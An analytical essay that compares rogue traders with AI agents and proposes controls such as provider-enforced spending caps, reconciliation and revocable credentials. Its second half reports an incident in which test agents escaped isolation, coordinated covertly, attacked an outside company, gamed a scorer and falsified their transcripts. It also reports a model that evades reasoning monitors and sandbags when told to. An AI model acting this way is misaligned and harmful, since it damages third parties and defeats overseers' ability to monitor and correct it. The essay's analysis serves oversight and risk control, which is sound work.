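AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent chooses the goods, the merchant sells them, and the merchant's processor handles the payment. A credential provider supplies the payment details, and the user approves the purchase on a screen called the trusted surface. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, and bars language models from the approval screen.

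These rules should stop an agent from approving its own mandate or persuading a checker to skip a check, as Rusnak apparently did with the clerk at Allfirst. But AP2 allows one organisation to play all five roles. A company that did so could end up like Barings' Singapore office, with the same people responsible for both the purchases and the checks. At a minimum, whoever instructs the agent should not be able to change the checking code.

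Similar problems can arise when agents deal with each other. In one example from South and colleagues, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data. Bob replies with exact permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a table, and either the user or Alice approves them. If Alice approves them, the agent that requested the data also decides how much of it to get.

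### Comparing the agent's records with somebody else's

To reconcile an agent's work, a company should compare the agent's records with those of whoever received or moved the money. Under AP2, the payment processor has to send a signed receipt to both the agent and the credential provider. The signature stops the agent from altering a receipt, but the agent could still withhold one, so the company should get its copies from the credential provider.

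This check would catch a fictitious refund, because the provider would have no record of it. To catch a purchase that the agent failed to record, staff also have to start from the provider's list and look for each payment in the company's books. Punjab National Bank never checked its SWIFT messages against its books in this way. The checks should run continuously or at unpredictable times, because the NAB traders evaded a daily check by knowing when it began.

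Staff shouldn't close a query just because the agent has given an explanation. UBS staff repeatedly did this with Adoboli, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation in seconds.

Reconciliation won't reveal that a genuine purchase had nothing to do with the agent's task, just as it missed Kerviel's real futures. To judge purpose, a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for and what the agent did. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes advice that brokers who use generative AI should log prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when. The version matters because a developer's update can change how an agent behaves even though its mandate stays the same. The company should keep these logs where the agent can't edit them.

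### Checking requests for money

As at Barings, requests for money can contradict false records. Suppose an agent reports that it spent $10,000 this week and received $9,000 in refunds, yet its prepaid account needs another $10,000. Either the refunds haven't arrived yet or they don't exist, and whoever refills the account should find out which before paying.

Automatic top-ups remove this check, because nobody has to decide whether to send more money. Credit cards weaken it by postponing the bill, much as Rusnak's prime brokerage accounts spared him daily requests for cash. Each agent should also have its own account, so that its payments aren't hidden in a larger total as Kerviel's were.

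An agent that runs far more processes than its task needs will raise the company's computing bill even if it buys nothing, so that bill deserves the same attention. A funding check does not help against harm that requires no spending, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### Taking an agent off duty

A company can do the equivalent of sending a trader on holiday by suspending an agent for a day and giving its work to somebody else. This is easier if the agent's authority is temporary. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a credential signed by the user that identifies the agent and its permissions and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke it. AP2 recommends that a mandate for unsupervised shopping last only as long as the task requires. Its sample mandate lasts one hour and lets the agent spend up to $200 at one merchant.

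Suspending an agent should expose false entries that it must keep renewing, as Rusnak and Kerviel had to renew theirs. It should also expose obligations that exist only in the agent's notes, just as a deputy manager's retirement exposed the unrecorded guarantees at Punjab National Bank.

Mandatory leave fails as a control if the agent has another way in, like the computer Rusnak used on holiday or the token that PocketOS's agent found. The company therefore has to revoke every credential the agent could reach, including tokens that would otherwise renew automatically, and stop any scheduled jobs or other agents it has started. The substitute should work from official records, because the suspended agent's notes may repeat the false entries or contain excuses for them.

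### Supervision

Breeden doubts that firms can keep a person in the loop for everything an agent does. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for digital industries, recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. SAFR also provides for human review and is meant for agents that might make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, according to Fintech News Singapore.

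Approval works only if the person reads the request. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who receive too many requests grant them without proper review. Citigroup's trader similarly dismissed 711 warnings in one window without reviewing them properly. IMDA wants organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight is still effective. One way would be to add a few improper requests to the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects.

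FINRA also points out that ordinary supervision relies on a degree of transparency and predictability that agents may lack, and that agents don't have the tacit knowledge that human employees do. A new clerk told to buy 5,000 chairs for an office of 50 people would probably ask whether the number was a mistake, while an agent might buy them without asking.

The supervisor needs the authority to stop the agent and a reliable way to do it. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone. Cancelling an agent's payment credentials at the provider would end its purchases even if the agent ignored the order to stop. Breeden also suggests considering kill switches for whole markets, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. These would protect other traders, but a single firm could lose a great deal, as Knight did, before anyone used one.

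### An illustration with 50 agents

Suppose a company runs 50 copies of a purchasing agent. Each can place 20 orders an hour of up to $5,000, and errors come to light after 24 hours. These are invented figures. Together the agents can spend

50 × 20 × $5,000 = $5 million an hour,

or $120 million before anyone notices. No single order looks alarming.

The company limits the agents' net spending to $50,000 and calculates the net figure from the agents' own entries. If the agents record a matching refund with every purchase, the net figure stays at zero and never reaches the limit. An agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by recording a refund when it had only requested one.

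| Control | Most the agents can spend in 24 hours |
|---|---:|
| None | $120 million |
| Net limit of $50,000, based on the agents' entries | $120 million |
| Gross cap of $1 million on each agent, enforced by the payment provider | $50 million |
| Gross cap of $1 million on all the agents together, enforced by the provider | $1 million |

If the agents worked at full speed, the shared cap would stop them after 12 minutes. But the cap must cover any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, the agents could spend $1 million just before midnight and another $1 million just after.

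The table shows exposure, the most the company could lose on these purchases. It will lose less if it can return or resell the goods.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that losses can't exceed the purchase price, but with leverage they can. If the agents used the $1 million as margin to buy index futures, at the ratio in CME Group's example, a 20 per cent fall in the index would cause a loss of about $2.6 million.

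**Contracts.** A payment cap limits what an agent spends now, but a contract can also commit the company to later payments. An agent that signs a three-year lease at $5,000 a month uses $5,000 of the cap but commits the company to $180,000. The company may be bound even if it never authorized the lease because, as South and colleagues explain, the doctrine of apparent authority can make an organization responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorized. How courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents is unsettled. Breeden lists liability for mistaken transactions among the main questions for regulators.

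A spending cap won't stop an agent from deleting a company's database, which may cost nothing and still ruin the company. Its managers have to limit the actions themselves, for example by delaying every deletion for 48 hours. A spending cap is also irrelevant to an agent that operates machinery, just as it would not have stopped the co-pilot who deliberately crashed the Germanwings plane.

### Repairing the inability argument

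The usual inability argument tests what an agent can acquire, *A*, and ignores what its deployer grants, *G*. A company can repair the argument by putting a ceiling on *G*. Let *C* be the gross cap for one period, *D* the number of periods in which the agent could spend before somebody stops it, and *m* the most the company could lose on each dollar committed. The argument then requires

*A* + *m* × *C* × *D* + *U* < *H*

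where *U* stands for authority that the cap doesn't cover, and *H* for the harm in question. With a cap that resets at midnight, the purchasing agents have *m* = 1, *C* = $1 million and *D* = 2, so the middle term is $2 million. If they can also delete the company's only customer database, *U* may be far larger than that, and the company has to remove that access or make a separate case for it.

The argument depends on six premises, most of which were false in at least one of the earlier cases.

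| Premise | Evidence needed | Where it was false |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows everything the agent can use | A search of every file, account and tool within its reach, and a test of what each credential allows | PocketOS |
| The cap covers all copies of the agent and all spending, without deducting refunds | Attempts to beat it with oversized, split and falsely refunded payments, checked in the provider's records | Société Générale |
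| The agent can't obtain a higher cap or borrow in the company's name | A list of who can raise the cap, and convincing but improper requests to those people and to lenders | Barings, Allfirst |
| Somebody will stop the agent within *D* periods | Planted breaches, timed until payments actually stop | UBS |
| No dollar committed can cost more than *m* dollars | Hard restrictions on leverage, options and long contracts | Barings |
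| The agent can't acquire much by its own efforts | The usual capability tests, with the granted access switched on | – |

The premise about detection is the hardest to prove. If the company plants 100 breaches and its staff stop all of them in time, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. Société Générale's check of 315 employees left similar room for doubt despite its perfect result. The agent might also find a method that the testers didn't think of. If *D* is doubtful, the company should use a limit that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a breach, such as a total budget that, once spent, only a person can renew.

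The evidence also goes out of date. A new model, a higher limit or access to one more shared folder can make a premise false, so the company would have to repeat the tests after each change. Barings did not revise its controls when Leeson began trading for the bank itself.

Clymer and colleagues would probably call much of this a control argument, because it relies on restrictions rather than on the agent's lack of skill. That seems right, but the repaired version keeps the main advantage of the inability argument. If the outside cap holds, the company can estimate roughly how much money it could lose without knowing whether the agent is honest.

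### The cost of tight limits

Companies use agents because agents work quickly and don't need approval for every step. If an agent keeps stopping at its limits to wait for permission, the company may be better off giving the work to a person.

This objection is less serious when the cap is well above normal use. Suppose the 50 purchasing agents normally place 1,000 orders a day worth $200,000 in total. A $1 million cap would be five times their normal spending, so on most days it would not interfere with their work. It would still reduce the maximum exposure from $120 million to at most $2 million.

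Human approval is practical when few orders require it. If 1 per cent of the 1,000 daily orders go to a reviewer who spends three minutes on each, the work takes half an hour a day. At 10 per cent it takes five hours, and the reviewer will probably start approving orders without reading them. South and colleagues therefore want automatic rules for common cases, with people deciding only the rare or sensitive ones.

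A company that needs its agents to spend more can shorten the detection lag instead of accepting a larger possible loss. A cap of $1 million an hour with detection within an hour leaves the same exposure as a cap of $1 million a day with detection within a day, but it lets the agents spend up to $24 million a day. Raising the cap because an agent has had good results is riskier, since an agent that doubles its bets after losses can also have good results for a while.

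The objection is right for some work. Barings' authorized arbitrage required very large positions, so a cap low enough to prevent a ruinous loss might also have prevented the arbitrage. A company in that position has to keep enough capital to survive the loss, leave the decision to a person or turn down the business. Breeden reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so few have had to make that choice with agents so far, though she warns that this could change quickly.

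## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Most rogue traders worked alone, had careers to lose and spent much of their time keeping false records in order. An AI agent may differ in all three respects. Some of these differences make agents safer than traders, and others make them more dangerous. Much of the best evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

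### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

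The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. One agent found that others could read the names of folders it created there, and used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one posted Hugging Face credentials it had found on the public internet, and about 700 agents then attacked the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they took administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

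The agents built the message board with the ordinary permissions they needed to install software. But they reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, and they entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials. In terms of the inability argument, the board came from *G* and the attack from *A*. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an agent with a trading account would behave, and much better evidence about what many copies of a model may do when they can communicate.

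### Motive

Rogue traders wanted bonuses or status, or hoped to win back losses, whereas the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. The investigators used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the test's scorer worked, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

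OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used that to give itself further rights, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

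Rusnak's bonus at Allfirst, like a faulty training reward, rewarded reported results however they were achieved. But a person can refuse the temptation of a bonus, while a training reward changes the model itself, and the resulting habit can persist in later work where nobody is offering a reward. A developer who finds the faulty reward can also remove it and train the model again, an option no bank has with a trader.

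An agent may also do harm because an outsider has manipulated it. The RUSI paper warns that criminals or hostile states could subvert AI systems, and that how this works is less well understood than the manipulation of humans. The agents' message board had no controls on who could post under which name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. Many agents took assignments from the board, so an outsider who could post there might have directed some of them, whereas someone who wants to corrupt traders has to win them over one at a time.

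An AI agent has no debts to pay or lifestyle to support, so it lacks a personal financial motive for fraud. This also makes some investigations harder, because a company looking for the person who gained from a false entry may find that nobody did.

### Deterrence

A trader who breaks his mandate risks losing his job and reputation and going to prison. Kerviel and Adoboli broke theirs anyway, but their cases can't show how many other traders the same risk deterred. It is hard to see how any of these penalties could deter a model.

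The ExploitGym agents did expect one penalty. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they concluded from a paper describing the test that the scorer would read their transcripts (the records of what they had done) and fail any agent that had cheated. They responded by looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, and at least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Rogue traders reacted to position limits in much the same way, by entering false trades.

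Agents that had already seen a calculated flag considered themselves "poisoned", meaning the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Other agents pressed them to try experiments that would probably end their runs but give the rest useful information. One of the poisoned agents agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. A trader with an enormous hidden loss is in a similar position, because losing more will hardly make his punishment worse.

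Developers can correct a model instead of deterring it, and the correction reaches every copy, whereas dismissing a rogue trader does not correct a bank's other traders. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. However, OpenAI made this measurement itself, and half the previous rate could still mean a lot of misbehaviour across millions of tasks.

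### Many copies of one model

The largest group of offenders in the trading cases was the four-person team at National Australia Bank, but a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, all with the same flaws.

If each of 100 traders independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going rogue in a given year, at least one will do so in about 10 per cent of years, and two or more in fewer than 1 year in 200. If the traders are replaced with 100 copies of a model that all go rogue in the same circumstances, and those circumstances have a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising each year, the average number of rogues is still 0.1 a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 there are none, and in the other year there are 100. A firm with enough capital to survive only one rogue would survive nearly all the years in which any trader went rogue, but it would not survive the year in which all the agents did. A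 long record of safe years would give it little warning of this.

Real copies probably behave somewhere between these extremes. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely because they mistakenly believed they had to get around a scorer that read transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

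The agents acted alike partly because they were in similar situations. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used to get the flag. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The other agents in the attack, about 5 per cent, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so using a second model from the same developer doesn't guarantee different behaviour.

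Working together also let the agents do things that one agent could not. An agent shut down when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer worked. Some agents therefore left scripts to report on the scorer after the submission, and only other agents could benefit from those reports. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others.

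Colleagues sometimes expose a rogue trader, as junior staff did at National Australia Bank. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis doubts that agents will do the same, because an agent is less likely than a conscientious employee to hesitate, object or report a concern. The attack is evidence for his view. The investigators found no agent that alerted a person and only three to six that considered it. Some agents showed restraint. One refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system. More often, an agent noticed that the attack was outside its task and carried on. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents saw no easy way to contact a person and didn't look for one.

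The similarity of copies also helps developers, because finding a flaw in one copy means finding it in all of them. They can test the model in thousands of situations before giving any copy an account. But testing single agents would have missed much of what happened in July, so developers also need to test large groups of agents that can communicate.

### Speed and the work of hiding

Kerviel had to work constantly to conceal what he was doing, so compulsory leave might have exposed him. An agent does not need time off, and once one agent has found a way to hide something, others can easily copy it. On 9 July an agent posted code that falsified part of the recorded output of its commands. At least a dozen agents worked on such techniques, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results. With the most advanced version, an agent's transcript showed one command while the computer ran another.

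Concealment still took some effort. Several agents crashed or lost the ability to run commands while experimenting, and the preparations were visible in their transcripts. The false entries investigators found were all small tests. The agents showed that they could easily share a method of concealment, but nobody has found them using it to sustain a long deception like Kerviel's.

The harm came quickly. Agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's production systems about 30 hours after the discovery of the company's credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. OpenAI took 11 days to notice, counting from 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet in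 this test. That is far shorter than the 32 months at Barings, but the agents had finished the attack by then.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The comparison with rogue traders holds here, since staff at Société Générale also investigated alerts and then closed them.

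### Logs and written reasoning

The best reason to think agents are safer than traders is that a company can test an agent before use, then record and replay what it does. The inquiries into Barings, Allfirst and Société Générale all lacked important witnesses. But the investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

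The investigators could not read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read the whole set at that length. So they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 of computing. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time. In one case it summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private repository without making clear that this was dishonest. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A bank would take a similar risk if it asked one of Kerviel's colleagues to investigate him.

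The logs were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile as worded. They may both be right if OpenAI means that no agent changed log entries after they were recorded, because the investigators found no successful case of that either. But storing a log out of the agent's reach doesn't make it reliable if the agent controls the computer that supplies the entries.

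Chains of thought were unusually good evidence in July because agents wrote openly about how they would deceive the scorer. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This kind of monitoring works only while models write down what matters in a form that people can follow. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

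By September, a model's written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence for investigators. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. A model with more of this control can more easily leave out incriminating information.

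Forkast links the problem to a new design that makes Astra's internal work harder to read. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other developers taking the design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

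OpenAI still relies on written reasoning. It monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use the model with tools, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a description of such monitoring as "a core part" of the company's safety work. But OpenAI also says that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their chains of thought. There are reasons not to exaggerate the decline in monitorability. Most of the evasion happened when testers asked for it, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, which makes it a little like a trader whose conduct has improved while his emails have become more guarded.

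Even if written reasoning becomes useless, a record of an agent's actions and the ability to rerun it would still give investigators more than the banks had. But investigators need the model to rerun the agent, and they could not use the internal model from the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

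### Who bears the loss

Kerviel's losses fell mainly on Société Générale and its owners, and the bank's credit limited how much he could lose. Trading can also affect outsiders, as when Citigroup's mistaken order moved share prices across Europe. But an agent with access to code or infrastructure can more easily harm people who have no dealings with its owner. OpenAI's test, for example, affected Hugging Face, which had no part in it.

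Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes another attack, in May 2026, on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers attributed it to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. When much of the damage falls on others, a company has less reason to prevent it than a bank risking its own capital.

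A limit on money would not have prevented the Germanwings crash, and it would not contain an agent that can change widely used software or operate laboratory equipment. Such abilities could make some agents much more dangerous than a trader. For now, RUSI points out, most AI systems have little ability to act directly on physical objects, though it expects robots to give them more.

A company can choose how much access to give an agent. Many agents need only a few files, while a trader can't do the job without the bank's credit. An agent with narrow access is safer than a trader in this respect, if it can't break out of its limits as the ExploitGym agents did.

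### Who answers for an agent

A French court sent Kerviel to prison, and British and Swiss regulators penalised UBS over Adoboli's trading. When an AI agent causes harm, responsibility has to fall on a person or a company, and it's often unclear which. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that courts can use existing legal principles to trace responsibility through five layers of human choices. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists them as the system's objective, its training, the way a company deploys it, the user's instructions, and monitoring and repair afterwards.

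In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was responsible for every layer. It chose the test, trained the models, ran them with some safeguards switched off, gave them their tasks and decided how to respond to the alarm in June. When a business buys an agent from a developer, different companies control different layers, and each can blame another.

Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that is told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, for a bill of $100,000 instead of $1,000. The customer might accuse the provider of gross negligence to recover more than the contract's cap on damages. The provider may have already tried to rule this out. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

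Legislators may move responsibility in the other direction. On 1 October 2026 the US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make both the developers of agents that hack and the businesses that run them liable under civil and criminal law. In December, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking in July.

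In June, a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes for search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. The case concerned statements rather than actions, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to escape liability by blaming its AI agent.

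Uncertainty about who is liable makes agents more dangerous if every company involved expects someone else to pay. Courts can't punish an agent, but this makes little difference to compensation, because punishing a trader recovers little of the loss. Kerviel owed his bank only €1 million of the €4.9 billion it lost. A company that uses an agent also has no rogue employee to blame, which could make its own failures harder to excuse.

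### Whether traders make agents look too safe or too dangerous

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last such warning. This is a personal opinion, but it fits the view that comparing agents to rogue traders makes the agents look too safe. None of the bank cases involved hundreds of offenders who shared discoveries within hours and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their work. OpenAI calls the incident the first known unauthorized attack by a group of automated agents. If that is right, the bank cases include no example of the pattern that would most worry a company with many agents.

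The opposite view is that famous disasters make agents look more dangerous than they are. Spinellis compares much of the resistance to delegating work to AI with earlier panics about technology, such as the one that led to laws requiring a person with a red flag to walk in front of early cars. He adds that cars did prove dangerous, since road crashes now kill about a million people a year. He would let agents do work that is limited, visible and reversible, and has objective checks.

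OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, it found that the software and instructions it uses in its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold.

Having many copies weakens that protection. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its restrictions. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If better instructions cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 10 per cent. That is a big improvement, but only a tenfold one, even though each agent is 100 times less likely to succeed. A single success may be enough if that agent can post its discovery. In July, one agent found the credentials that hundreds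 of others then relied on.

The argument that traders exaggerate the danger is therefore strongest for a single agent with narrow access, a thoroughly tested model and a log it can't influence. For thousands of copies that can communicate and reach other people's systems, the bank cases probably understate the danger. Agents are easier to control than traders in some ways, but that helps only if people use the controls. In June 2026 OpenAI could have stopped the test that set off its alarm, but the staff on call decided to let it continue.
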